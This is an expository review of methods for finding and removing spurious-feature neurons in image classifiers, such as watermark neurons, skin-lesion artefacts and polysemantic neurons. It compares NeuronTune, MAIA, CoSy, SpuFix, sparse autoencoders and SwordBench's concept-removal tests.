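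An auditor who searches for neurons by typing "watermark" must first think of watermarks. A more promising way to find unsuspected artefacts is to list the concepts one would expect for a class, then look at the important neurons that match none of them. Dreyer and colleagues did this for the class "ox", measuring importance with a relative of LRP that divides the class score among neurons. Some important neurons matched none of the listed phrases better than they matched the empty phrase. These neurons' pictures showed an Indian person, palm trees and watermarks.

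The watermark neuron, number 800, was also highly relevant for "Lakeland terrier", "bulletproof vest" and "safe". *Mark My Words* had already found that "safe" was sensitive to Chinese watermarks, so two quite different methods agree on this class. Unlike DORA's outliers, these neurons are candidates because they matter to a class and nobody can explain why. That is closer to what an auditor wants to know, although a person still has to recognise what the pictures have in common.

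A neuron's name doesn't establish that it detects only one thing. The paper uses the number 179, in the same layer, for both a long-fur neuron and the neuron for an Indian person. This may be a mistake, or the neuron may respond to both. Averaging 30 embeddings could easily hide such a mixture, much as DORA's averaging over synthetic images can.

### Comparing a network with what it should know

Dreyer and colleagues turned this into a more formal audit with two lists of phrases per class. For "ox", the valid list included curved horns and a wide muzzle, and the spurious list included palm trees and watermarks. Each neuron gets two scores, its best match on each list, and the auditor looks for neurons that are important to the class but match only the spurious list.

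They repeated the valid-list comparison for 26 other ImageNet classes, and every class had at least one important neuron that matched no valid concept. The network used snow for "shovel", children for "screwdriver" and Black people for "steel drum". FSCA had also linked shovels to snow. Most of these are context rather than artefacts in the narrow sense, though the "steel drum" example could lead to unfair errors. The standard is also strict, because a single background neuron is enough for a class to fail.

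To test whether these spurious features affect the network's answer, the researchers used an image generator to make pictures that had the features but no ox. When the generated pictures had just one feature (an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart), the "ox" logit separated them from pictures of real oxen with an AUROC above 0.98. With all three features, the AUROC fell to 0.91, which means that if one picture of each kind is chosen at random, the one without an ox gets the higher "ox" logit about 9 per cent of the time. "Ox" was also among the network's top five answers for more than half of these three-feature pictures.

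This is evidence that the classifier depends on the features, at least when they occur together. It isn't very strong, because the network has to give every picture five top answers, and few of the 1,000 classes fit a man pulling a cart under palm trees. It also doesn't show that the neurons identified earlier are responsible, because the researchers changed the pictures, not the neurons.

### Switching off 40 neurons in a skin-lesion classifier

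Dreyer and colleagues switched neurons off in their medical audit. They trained VGG-16 to distinguish melanoma from other skin lesions in a public collection of close-up photographs. Doctors often use the ABCDE rule for this (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving). The researchers wrote phrases for what the rule describes, such as "ragged border" and "blue-white veil", and for artefacts known from earlier work, such as rulers, plasters, hairs and reddened skin. They matched neurons with these phrases using a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions.

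The network had learned several of the valid signs, but it also had neurons for the artefacts. Neuron 403 responded to measurement scales, neuron 508 to blue plasters and neuron 272 to red skin. The relevance scores suggested that red skin and blue plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma", while scales counted slightly more towards melanoma.

They labelled 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output as artefact neurons and tried two remedies. The first was to remove these neurons without further training. The second was to take out training pictures that contained the artefacts, paste artefacts at random onto others so that a plaster no longer indicated a diagnosis, and retrain the network. Both remedies slightly raised accuracy on clean test pictures, for melanomas from 71.4 to 72.8 per cent.

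They then added artefacts to the clean test pictures, either pasting in rulers and plasters cut from real photographs or giving the whole picture a reddish tint. Removing the 40 neurons made the network only slightly less sensitive to these artefacts. Even after the removal, the red tint lowered its accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20 per cent. Only retraining greatly reduced the sensitivity to artefacts.

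This result is useful because it tests the assumption behind most neuron audits. The neurons' labels looked right, and the relevance scores indicated that the classifier used these neurons. But the classifier kept using the artefacts after the neurons were switched off, which means that much of the information must have reached the output through unlabelled neurons. SemanticLens relies on the photographs that activate a neuron most, so a neuron that responds mainly to pink lesions and moderately to red skin would probably be labelled valid and stay in the network.

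The red tint is a hard case because it changes the colour of the lesion as well as the skin around it, and colour is a legitimate sign of melanoma. Some loss of accuracy might therefore be unavoidable, but that can't explain all of it, because the retrained network performed much better with the same artefacts. Leaving out a few neurons worked better in the DenseNet-161 experiment in *Mark My Words*, but there the researchers trained a new last layer on the remaining neurons and measured only how the logits responded.

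### Finding neurons through the classifier's mistakes

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, combined switching neurons off with retraining, and they didn't try to name the neurons at all. Their method looks for neurons that are more active when the classifier is wrong. For neuron i and class y, the spuriousness score is

score = median activation on misclassified pictures of y − median activation on correctly classified pictures of y

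In Waterbirds, a biased classifier tends to misclassify water birds on land. Suppose a neuron that responds to forest has a median activation of 2.0 on misclassified water birds and 0.3 on correctly classified ones. Its score is the difference, 1.7, and NeuronTune flags it because the score is above zero. A neuron for webbed feet might have medians of 0.9 and 1.6, for a score of −0.7. A neuron for water also gets a negative score for water birds, since the correctly classified ones are mostly on water. But it gets a positive score for land birds, because the misclassified ones tend to be on water, and one positive score is enough to flag a neuron.

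NeuronTune then sets the flagged neurons to zero and retrains the last layer on equal numbers of pictures from each class. It repeats both steps several times. The results below are for ResNet-50 and give the accuracy on the worst group, such as water birds on land:

| Network | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Last layer retrained with all neurons | 82.7% | 53.9% |
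| Last layer retrained without the flagged neurons | 92.2% | 83.1% |
| The same, with half the validation pictures used for flagging and half for retraining | 92.5% | 87.3% |

The second row is an important control because retraining on balanced classes helps by itself. Switching off the flagged neurons added another 9.5 points on Waterbirds and 29.2 on CelebA, which is good evidence that these neurons, as a group, had been helping the classifier use the shortcut. Average accuracy fell from 97.3 to 94.4 per cent on Waterbirds, and by slightly more on CelebA.

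The neurons had to be switched off completely. On CelebA, in the version that splits the validation pictures, worst-group accuracy was 73.0 per cent with no suppression, 71.5 per cent when the flagged activations were multiplied by 0.2, and 87.3 per cent when they were set to zero. Shrinking an activation to a fifth doesn't help because retraining can make its weight five times as large and cancel the change.

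### What a flag from NeuronTune means

A flag is much weaker evidence about a single neuron than the table is about the group. Zheng and colleagues state that a flagged neuron need not represent only spurious features, and that separating spurious from useful features inside a network is inherently difficult. The threshold of zero weakens the evidence further, because a neuron unrelated to the errors should have about an even chance of a positive score for each class. If scores were independent across classes, NeuronTune would flag three-quarters of such neurons in a two-class task and 511 out of 512 in a nine-class task.

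NeuronTune also switches a flagged neuron off for every class, even if the neuron's score was positive for only one. Zheng and colleagues argue that in a well-defined task, a feature that misleads the classifier about one class can't be essential to another. That is reasonable when the task is to tell land birds from water birds, but doubtful for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, where writing in an image is a fair cue for "book jacket" and a misleading one for "broom". They tested NeuronTune on tasks with at most nine classes.

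The method learns from the network's mistakes, so it needs pictures on which the shortcut fails. When Zheng and colleagues flagged neurons using the training pictures, which the network had partly memorised, worst-group accuracy reached only 78.0 per cent on Waterbirds and 58.5 per cent on CelebA. The ordinary validation photographs would probably not be enough for the Chinese watermarks either. The cartons in them have no watermarks, so neuron 154 should respond about equally weakly to the cartons ResNet18 classifies correctly and the ones it gets wrong.

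They also proved, for a simplified linear network, that their procedure brings it closer to an unbiased one. The weight on the spurious part of the input stays the same, and the improvement comes from a better weight on the part that defines the class. The proof therefore gives reason to expect better accuracy, but it doesn't show that the network stops using the shortcut.

### Keeping the good neurons instead

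An auditor can instead look for neurons that ignore the background and discard the rest. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) ranked the neurons of two networks by how much they focus on the object rather than its surroundings. For ResNet-50, a new last layer that used only the top 50 neurons was clearly more accurate on the worst group than one that used them all, and using the top 260 still helped somewhat.

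The same selection made the results worse with DINOv2, a newer vision network trained without labels. Its neurons differed less in how much they focused on the background, and the researchers concluded that most likely none was purely spurious or purely free of spurious features. Some networks may therefore have no separate artefact neurons to remove. Audits of newer models need to allow for this, since nearly all the artefact neurons described so far come from convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

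Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, left the choice of neurons to a program that runs its own experiments. Their agent, MAIA, uses GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images. It receives a question about a neuron, writes short computer programs to investigate it, looks at the results and decides what to try next. It can

- retrieve the 15 ImageNet validation photographs that excite the neuron most,
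- generate new pictures from a description,
- edit existing pictures, for example by adding antelope horns to a horse,
- ask a second copy of GPT-4V, which hasn't seen the earlier experiments, what a set of pictures has in common.

MAIA's editing tool lets it test neurons on new images, which methods that only describe existing photographs cannot do. If a neuron's top photographs show huskies on snow, MAIA can request images of a husky on a beach and of snow without a husky, then compare the activations. If the neuron responds equally to the husky in every setting, and not to the settings alone, it is at least not a snow detector. These tests give some evidence about what a neuron does not respond to, which the other audits hardly provide, but they cover only the alternatives that MAIA tries.

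MIT CSAIL's project website, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, describes how the researchers applied MAIA to Spawrious, a synthetic collection of pictures of four dog breeds. Each breed appears mostly against its own background in the training pictures, such as snow, jungle, desert or beach, but the pairings are mixed up in the test pictures. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on the collection and had MAIA look for neurons in the final layer that predict a single breed whatever the background. They report that selecting these neurons made the classifier less sensitive to the spurious features.

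The test pictures break the link between breed and background, so an improvement on them is evidence that the classifier had depended on the discarded neurons. It doesn't show that every discarded neuron detected backgrounds, because the selection would also discard a neuron that responds to two breeds. The planted backgrounds are large and easy to describe. MAIA's tools seem less suited to a faint watermark, which an image generator may not be able to draw convincingly.

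Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA could describe neurons about as well as human experts in many cases. But they warn that it needs human steering, because it tends to seek confirmation of its first hypothesis and to draw conclusions from a few images. An auditor who uses such an agent on hundreds of neurons would have to check some of its experiments as well as the names it returns.

### Later agents and the audits of 2026

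Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built an agent that proposes and tests visual attributes that a whole model may rely on, without tying them to particular neurons. For many users, such as a hospital that needs to know whether plasters change the diagnosis, this reliance matters more than which neuron detects the attribute.

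*AnyBottle* (2026) works only with single units and uses MAIA to name them. Many of these units are features that a second network has learned from a layer's activations, rather than ordinary neurons. The agent is instructed to prefer small experiments of one to three generated or edited pictures and to conclude after 25 rounds. If every round held one such experiment, a name would rest on at most 75 new pictures plus the top photographs. That is more than the five pictures per neuron that Singla and Feizi's workers saw, but the agent could still run into the small-sample problem that MAIA's developers described.

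*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) automates the whole sequence of naming, judging and switching off for CLIP. It works on the network's weight matrices, each of which one can write as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part detects one pattern of activations, v, and responds by adding another, u, with strength σ. Setting σ to zero removes that part and leaves the others unchanged. The last four layers of the CLIP model in this study have 4,096 such patterns, too many for a person to inspect.

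A program first describes each pattern with five concepts. A language model, GPT-5-mini, then rates from 1 to 5 how strongly these concepts relate to "background" or "location". The method sets σ to zero for every pattern rated 3 or higher. The researchers used this to make CLIP less dependent on backgrounds in Waterbirds. The search needs no photographs, so in principle it would suit the situation DORA was designed for.

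GPT-5-mini can judge patterns only by the criteria in its instructions, which cover backgrounds and locations because the shortcut in Waterbirds is well known. An auditor looking for watermarks would have to add them to the instructions. The method can also delete a pattern that carries information about both the bird and its surroundings, because a rating of 3, the middle of the scale, is enough for deletion.

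## When one neuron responds to several concepts

Switching off a single neuron can do harm as well as good, as can deleting a pattern that carries information about both a bird and its surroundings. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) found such neurons in the feature-extractor layer of ResNet-50. Neuron 1381 responds to printed letters and to orcas, and neuron 915 to badgers and to the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. An auditor who stamped text onto photographs might find neuron 1381 and call it a text detector. Switching it off could make the network worse at recognising orcas.

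### Why neurons mix concepts

A likely reason is that a network needs more features than it has neurons. ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons in this layer for 1,000 classes, and most classes need several features. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, A and B. Text produces the activations (1, 0), fences produce (0, 1) and zebra stripes produce (0.7, 0.7). The next layer can distinguish all three using both numbers, although neuron A responds to both text and stripes. If text and a fence appear in the same picture, the activations are (1, 1), which look like very strong stripes. But this rarely happens if most features are absent from most pictures, so the network gains a third feature with few errors. Researchers call this superposition.

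To estimate how common mixed neurons are, Dreyer and colleagues took the 100 photographs that most activated each neuron and cropped them to the part that activated it. They converted the crops into CLIP embeddings and split them into two groups. If the groups are much further apart than the crops within each group, the neuron probably responds to two different things. This separation was clearest for a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons, and most of the others seemed to respond to one thing. However, three of five neurons they drew at random were mixed. Five neurons are too few to estimate a share, but the result suggests that there may be more mixed neurons than those few hundred. The method can also miss concepts that activate a neuron only moderately, because it uses only the top 100 photographs.

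Sometimes it isn't clear whether a neuron responds to one concept or several. CLIP put the pictures for neuron 271 into separate groups of toy windmills and dogs, but the neuron seems to respond to triangular shapes, which the windmills and the dogs' ears share. A neuron can look polysemantic only because nobody has thought of the feature its pictures have in common.

### A neuron for text and fences

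An invented example shows how a mixed neuron can pass the usual test. Suppose that among 10,000 photographs, 100 contain text and 200 others contain a fence. A neuron has an activation of 5 on all 300 and 0 on the rest. A photograph with text then beats 9,700 of the 9,900 photographs without text and ties with the other 200. Counting a tie as half a win, the AUROC for text is

(9,700 + 100) / 9,900 ≈ 0.99

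The AUROC for fences is 0.995. Two auditors who each tested a different concept would both have excellent evidence for their own label. Stamping text onto copies of all 10,000 photographs wouldn't help, because the neuron would still score about 0.985.

Now suppose the neuron has a weight of 0.8 for "carton" and 1.2 for "worm fence", another ImageNet class. Setting the neuron to zero lowers the "carton" logit of every picture with text by 4, as intended. But it also lowers the "worm fence" logit of every picture with a fence by 6. If one of these pictures had logits of 14 for "worm fence" and 10 for "barn", and the neuron has no weight for "barn", the network now classifies the picture as a barn.

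An auditor who checked only overall accuracy would probably miss this. Even if the network misclassified all 50 worm fences in the ImageNet validation set, its accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. Checking each class separately would reveal the damage. Dreyer and colleagues did not switch off neuron 1381, so the effect on accuracy for orcas is unknown.

### How averaging blurs the EA distance

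Bykov and colleagues concede that mixed neurons are also a problem for DORA's distances, because DORA averages the responses to all the images made for a neuron.

Suppose neuron M responds to text and fences, T only to text and F only to fences. Text images give M, T and F the activations (10, 10, 0), and fence images give (10, 0, 10). If half of M's synthetic images show text and half show fences, its response vector is (10, 5, 5). The EA distance between T and F is 0.5, but M is only 0.26 from each. A text detector that also responds to fences is therefore closer to the ordinary fence detectors than one that responds only to text, which makes it harder to find as an outlier.

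One of the concepts can also be missing from all the images. If each run of the optimiser has a one-in-five chance of producing text, there is a 33 per cent chance that none of five images will contain any. M's response vector would then be identical to F's.

Bykov and colleagues note that a mixture should show up as high variance in the responses. In the example, T responds with 10 to half of M's images and with 0 to the other half. An auditor could look for such splits before averaging, but DORA doesn't. Bykov and colleagues leave the problem to future research and argue that simple averaging works well enough in practice. Much of their evidence comes from logits, though, which each correspond to only one class.

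### Testing a label with generated images

A direct way to check a neuron's label is to make new pictures that fit it. *CoSy* does this by giving the label to an image generator, usually Stable Diffusion XL. It then compares the neuron's activations on the generated pictures with its activations on ordinary photographs, using the AUROC and the mean activation difference (MAD). The MAD is the difference between the neuron's average activations on the two sets, divided by the standard deviation of its activations on the ordinary photographs.

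The researchers first checked the procedure on logits of four ImageNet networks. The correct class names had average AUROCs of 0.98 or 0.99, and random class names 0.44 to 0.49. Generated pictures activated the logits slightly more than photographs of the same class did, but the difference was small. They then tested labels for 50 random neurons near the output of each of six networks. The average AUROCs were:

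| Network | Training photographs | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161 | Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50 | Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to match a neuron's pictures with words from a list, here 20,000 common English words plus the class names. INVERT has an advantage in the AUROC comparison because it chooses labels by AUROC. By MAD, CLIP-Dissect did better on all four convolutional networks.

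MILAN's labels were often little better than random ones. This may be partly due to the image generator, since MILAN produces labels that are hard to draw, such as "white areas" and "nothing". But a label that an image generator can't illustrate may not help an auditor much. In a separate test on ResNet18, another method, FALCON, also scored close to chance, and all the methods did worse in earlier layers.

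The test is good at exposing wrong labels but much less useful for exposing incomplete ones. For example, the label "text" would score very well for the neuron that responds to both text and fences, because pictures of text excite that neuron far more than ordinary photographs do.

### Scores that miss half the answer

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) looked for this weakness in 18 measures of how well a label fits a neuron. They gave each measure two tests, both of which start with a correct label and a list of the pictures that show the concept. The first test removes about half the pictures from the list at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The second adds random pictures until the list is about twice as long, which makes the concept too broad. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases.

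The researchers required a drop of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a measure passed if the score dropped for over 90 per cent of neurons. They used real neurons from vision and language models as well as simulated ones. The table gives the share of real neurons for which the score dropped:

| Measure | Used by | Too narrow | Too broad | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top pictures that fit the label | Studies with crowd workers | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
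| AUROC | INVERT, CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% | No |
| MAD | CoSy | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
| Overlap divided by total area (IoU) | Network Dissection | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Pearson correlation | Some later work on vision models | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |

The F1 score, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) also passed. Two measures gave inconclusive results, and the rest failed.

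AUROC fails because most concepts are rare. Suppose a neuron responds perfectly to a concept that appears in 10 of 10,000 photographs. If someone removes the concept's label from five of the ten, those five count as lacking the concept, along with the other 9,990. The five photographs that are still labelled tie with the five that aren't, but they score higher than the other 9,990, so the AUROC falls only from 1 to 0.99975.

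A label that names only one of a mixed neuron's concepts is too narrow in this sense. For the neuron with 100 text and 200 fence photographs, the label "text or fence" has an AUROC of 1, and "text" alone still has 0.99. IoU, counted in photographs instead of areas, is 1 for "text or fence" but only 100/300, or 0.33, for "text", so an auditor would see that something is missing.

Despite these results, the stamping tests are evidence that a neuron responds to text, because they compare equal numbers of marked and unmarked pictures.

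Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each measure identifies the correct label for neurons whose concepts are known. Pearson correlation did best, scoring 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.76 for AUROC as INVERT and CoSy use it and 0.70 for MAD. So there is a good case for making correlation the standard measure. But calculating it requires knowing which pictures in the whole collection show the concept. We don't know this when we use generated pictures, because nobody has checked which of the ordinary photographs also contain text.

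### Removing a direction instead of a neuron

If a network spreads concepts over several neurons, an auditor can study a combination of neurons instead. A direction v assigns a weight to every neuron in the layer and has length 1. To remove it from a list of activations h, one computes

h′ = h − (v · h) v

Setting a neuron to zero is the special case in which v has a 1 for that neuron and 0 for all the others.

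Suppose a layer has three neurons. Text excites the first two in the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0), and fences excite the first and third in the direction (0.8, 0, 0.6). Setting the shared first neuron to zero leaves 36 per cent of the text signal in a picture of text and 36 per cent of the fence signal in a picture of a fence. Removing the text direction instead works better, leaving no text signal and 59 per cent of the fence signal. The fence signal is still weakened because the two directions overlap.

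In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched for the right directions separately for each ImageNet class. They used an adversarially trained ResNet50, as Singla and Feizi had done for *Salient ImageNet*. For every training picture of a class, they multiplied each neuron's activation by its weight for that class to get its contribution to the class logit. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these contributions vary most from picture to picture.

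For example, suppose two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to the "hummingbird" logit for most hummingbird pictures, but 5 and 2 when the picture includes a bird feeder. The difference is (2, 1), so a component in that direction detects the feeder even if both neurons also respond to other things. The logit is the sum of the components' contributions plus a constant, so the researchers could also calculate how much each component added to the logit.

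They generated a synthetic image for each of the 128 strongest components of a class, starting from plain grey, and kept the ten images that the network most confidently assigned to the class. A person viewed each image alongside five training pictures and their heatmaps for that component. A component counted as spurious if the synthetic image mainly showed something other than the class object, all five training pictures contained it, and the heatmaps focused on it. The review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 230 classes remained, including graffiti for "freight car", eucalyptus for "koala" and printed labels for "hard disc".

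### Whether components find more than neurons

According to Neuhaus and colleagues, the neuron-based search had found more spurious features than their own, 630 in 357 classes. But their criteria were stricter, because they wanted only features that could trigger the class without the object. For a fairer comparison, they calculated components for the network used in *Salient ImageNet* and compared the top five components for each class with the top five neurons. For "hummingbird", the five neurons highlighted similar pictures and missed the feeder, while the components found it. They report that the components generally covered more varied groups of pictures and revealed more spurious features.

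This is good evidence for their method as a whole, but it doesn't show that combining neurons was the reason, because the two methods also rank their candidates differently. A feeder is clearly visible in only 15 per cent of the hummingbird pictures. If a neuron contributes 4 to the logit for those pictures and 0 for the rest, its average contribution is 0.6. A neuron that contributes 1 for every picture would rank above it in *Salient ImageNet*, which ranked neurons by their average contribution. Principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variation, so the feeder would stand out. Single neurons could also be ranked by how much their contributions vary, but the researchers don't report trying this.

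To check that the features matter, they collected 75 real photographs for each of 100 features, all showing the feature without the class object. For instance, some pictures of bees on a feeder were classified as "hummingbird". For each class, they measured how well the predicted class probability separated these pictures from genuine pictures of the class. The mean AUROC was 0.63 for their own network and 0.88 for VOLO-D5, a much more accurate one. They included a picture only if at least two of four classifiers got it wrong, so the set was hard by design. But the spurious features also affected many networks that weren't used to select the pictures.

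Their remedy, SpuFix, subtracts a spurious component's contribution from the class logit whenever that contribution is positive. For their own network, the average AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.76, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.4 to 56.8 per cent. For VOLO-D5, the average AUROC rose from 0.882 to 0.907 with no loss of accuracy. Unlike setting a neuron to zero, SpuFix changes only the affected class, so it could remove the influence of graffiti on "freight car" while still letting graffiti influence other classes.

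The researchers had used the same components to choose the test pictures, which may have made SpuFix look better. However, they also tested it on 30 pictures collected without using the network, ten for each of three classes. The number wrongly assigned to these classes fell from 21 to 7.

### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

Dreyer and colleagues kept the neuron as the starting point but used the layer before it to separate its concepts. They assumed that letters and orcas excite neuron 1381 through different neurons in the earlier layer. For each of the neuron's 100 top photographs, their method calculates how much every earlier neuron i contributed:

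Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the earlier neuron's activation, and the second factor is how fast neuron k's activation changes with Aᵢ. The method then groups photographs with similar contributions. Each group becomes a "virtual neuron", and a new photograph belongs to the group whose average contributions are closest to its own.

Suppose two earlier neurons contribute (8, 1) on average for letters and (1, 9) for orcas. A new picture with contributions of (7, 2) would count as letters. Sorting pictures this way could in principle let someone switch off neuron 1381 for letters and leave it on for orcas. Dreyer and colleagues mention such corrections only as a topic for future work. The method would also assign a picture containing both letters and an orca to just one group.

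The virtual neurons were clearly more uniform than the original ones, at least as measured by CLIP. Grouping by contributions also worked better than grouping by the activations in the neuron's own layer, which depend on everything in the picture. For a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, for example, those activations also changed with unrelated aeroplanes and boats. The main weakness is that the user has to choose the number of groups. Two groups weren't enough for neuron 141, which seems to respond to three things. Another weakness is that the researchers relied on CLIP to judge similarity and didn't ask people.

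### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate all of a layer's concepts at once. It converts the layer's activations h into a long list of features z, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs h from z. A common version keeps only the k largest features for each picture. In *SwordBench*, each autoencoder had 32 times as many features as the layer had neurons, and k was 64.

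In the example with three neurons, an ideal autoencoder would learn one feature for text and another for fences. A fence picture would activate only the fence feature, so switching off the text feature would leave the picture's activations unchanged. Training doesn't guarantee this, because it optimises for accurate reconstruction with few features, whether or not each feature matches something people would recognise.

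*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that the features are useful. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues trained autoencoders on several layers of two ImageNet classifiers and used them to recognise pictures unlike the training data. Their method compares a picture's sparse features with the average features of the class that the network predicts. For pictures with unfamiliar content, the method's average AUROC on a vision transformer was 0.92, compared with 0.89 for the best of seven other methods. On ResNet-50 the method was only slightly ahead, at 0.896 to 0.893.

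They also had GPT-5.5 name each feature from the 25 pictures that activated it most. The names tended to fit ordinary pictures better than unfamiliar ones, so the features carry recognisable information. But this doesn't test whether each feature responds to a single concept, and names based on top pictures have the weakness that Oikarinen and colleagues identified. Part of the improvement also came from using several layers. A simpler method that compares raw activations gained more from the additional layers than theirs did.

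### Removing a watermark without other damage

*SwordBench* tests more directly whether researchers can remove one concept without disturbing others. In its watermark task, it removes a direction from the network's final representation of a picture and gives the result to a small classifier. It then measures two things. Collateral damage is the accuracy lost on pictures without the watermark. Steering disparity is the share of the watermark's harm that remains:

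(clean accuracy − accuracy on watermarked pictures after removal) / (clean accuracy − accuracy on watermarked pictures before removal)

If a watermark lowers accuracy from 90 to 60 per cent and the removal raises it to 84, the disparity is the remaining 6-point loss divided by the original 30-point loss, or 0.2.

The results for SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP, on two of the watermark tasks were:

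| How the direction was found | Detection, "husky on cat" | Harm left | Detection, "church on goldfish" | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.89 | 39% | 0.97 | 69% |
| Difference of means | 0.88 | 11% | 0.77 | 19% |
| Difference of means, through an autoencoder | 0.86 | 24% | 0.63 | 56% |
| AurA | 0.95 | 11% | 0.89 | 49% |
| LAT | 0.51 | 4% | 0.54 | 15% |

Detection is the F1 score for recognising the watermark. None of these methods reduced accuracy on clean pictures by more than 0.4 points, so it is possible to remove much of a watermark's effect with little damage elsewhere. But these tasks are fairly easy because they have only ten classes and a planted watermark.

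The directions that detected the watermark best were not the best ones to remove. A support vector machine needs only one reliable sign of the watermark to detect it, and removing that sign probably leaves the watermark's other effects in place. LAT compares each watermarked picture with a clean copy and finds the main direction of change, which is closer to what removal has to undo. An auditor can make such pairs only for an artefact they already know. LAT also made things worse on pictures with noise or blur, so it isn't a general solution.

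AurA gives each neuron a weight of 2 × (AUROC − 0.5), or zero if its AUROC is below 0.5. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.94 gets a weight of 0.88, and one with 0.6 gets 0.2. AurA is therefore a simple extension of the stamping tests that uses weak detectors as well as strong ones. AurA did no measurable damage to clean pictures in either task, but it left nearly half of the harm in the second task.

Natural photographs were harder. In CelebA, where the classifier had to recognise men, removing directions found by the difference of means lowered performance by an average of 15.3 points with DINOv2. The difference between bald and other people, for example, will include much of the difference between men and women. Removing directions found by the support vector machine lowered performance by only 0.02 points. On skin lesions, the drops were 9.0 points with the difference of means and 1.6 with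 the support vector machine.

Calculating the difference of means from the autoencoders' sparse features usually brought no improvement. A method that kept only 16 selected features had the lowest average damage on skin lesions, 0.7 points, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether it beat the support vector machine. *SwordBench* converts the sparse features back into a single direction and then removes that direction, so a fence picture can still lose part of its signal even if its text feature is zero, as in the three-neuron example. The benchmark doesn't test switching off the sparse feature itself, which should be an autoencoder's main advantage.

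### Where single neurons are enough

*SwordBench* also leaves out the simplest comparison, setting the few neurons with the highest AUROC to zero. Its results therefore don't show how much better a fitted direction works than this. Removing a handful of neurons has sometimes been enough to reduce an artefact's effect, as in the earlier tests with MILAN and DenseNet-161. It makes little difference that a neuron responds to several concepts if the others don't matter for the task. For example, a skin clinic can switch off a neuron that responds to letters and orcas because its classifier doesn't need to recognise orcas.

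Neurons also exist in every network and need no fitting, so two auditors who examine neuron 154 are looking at the same thing. Two autoencoders trained on the same layer may learn different features, and the results depend on settings such as k. Principal components depend on the pictures used to calculate them.

This matters most for an auditor without the original training data. If the hospital trained a sparse autoencoder on its own X-rays, nothing in those images would lead the autoencoder to learn a feature for Chinese characters, but neuron 154 and its neighbours would still be in the network.
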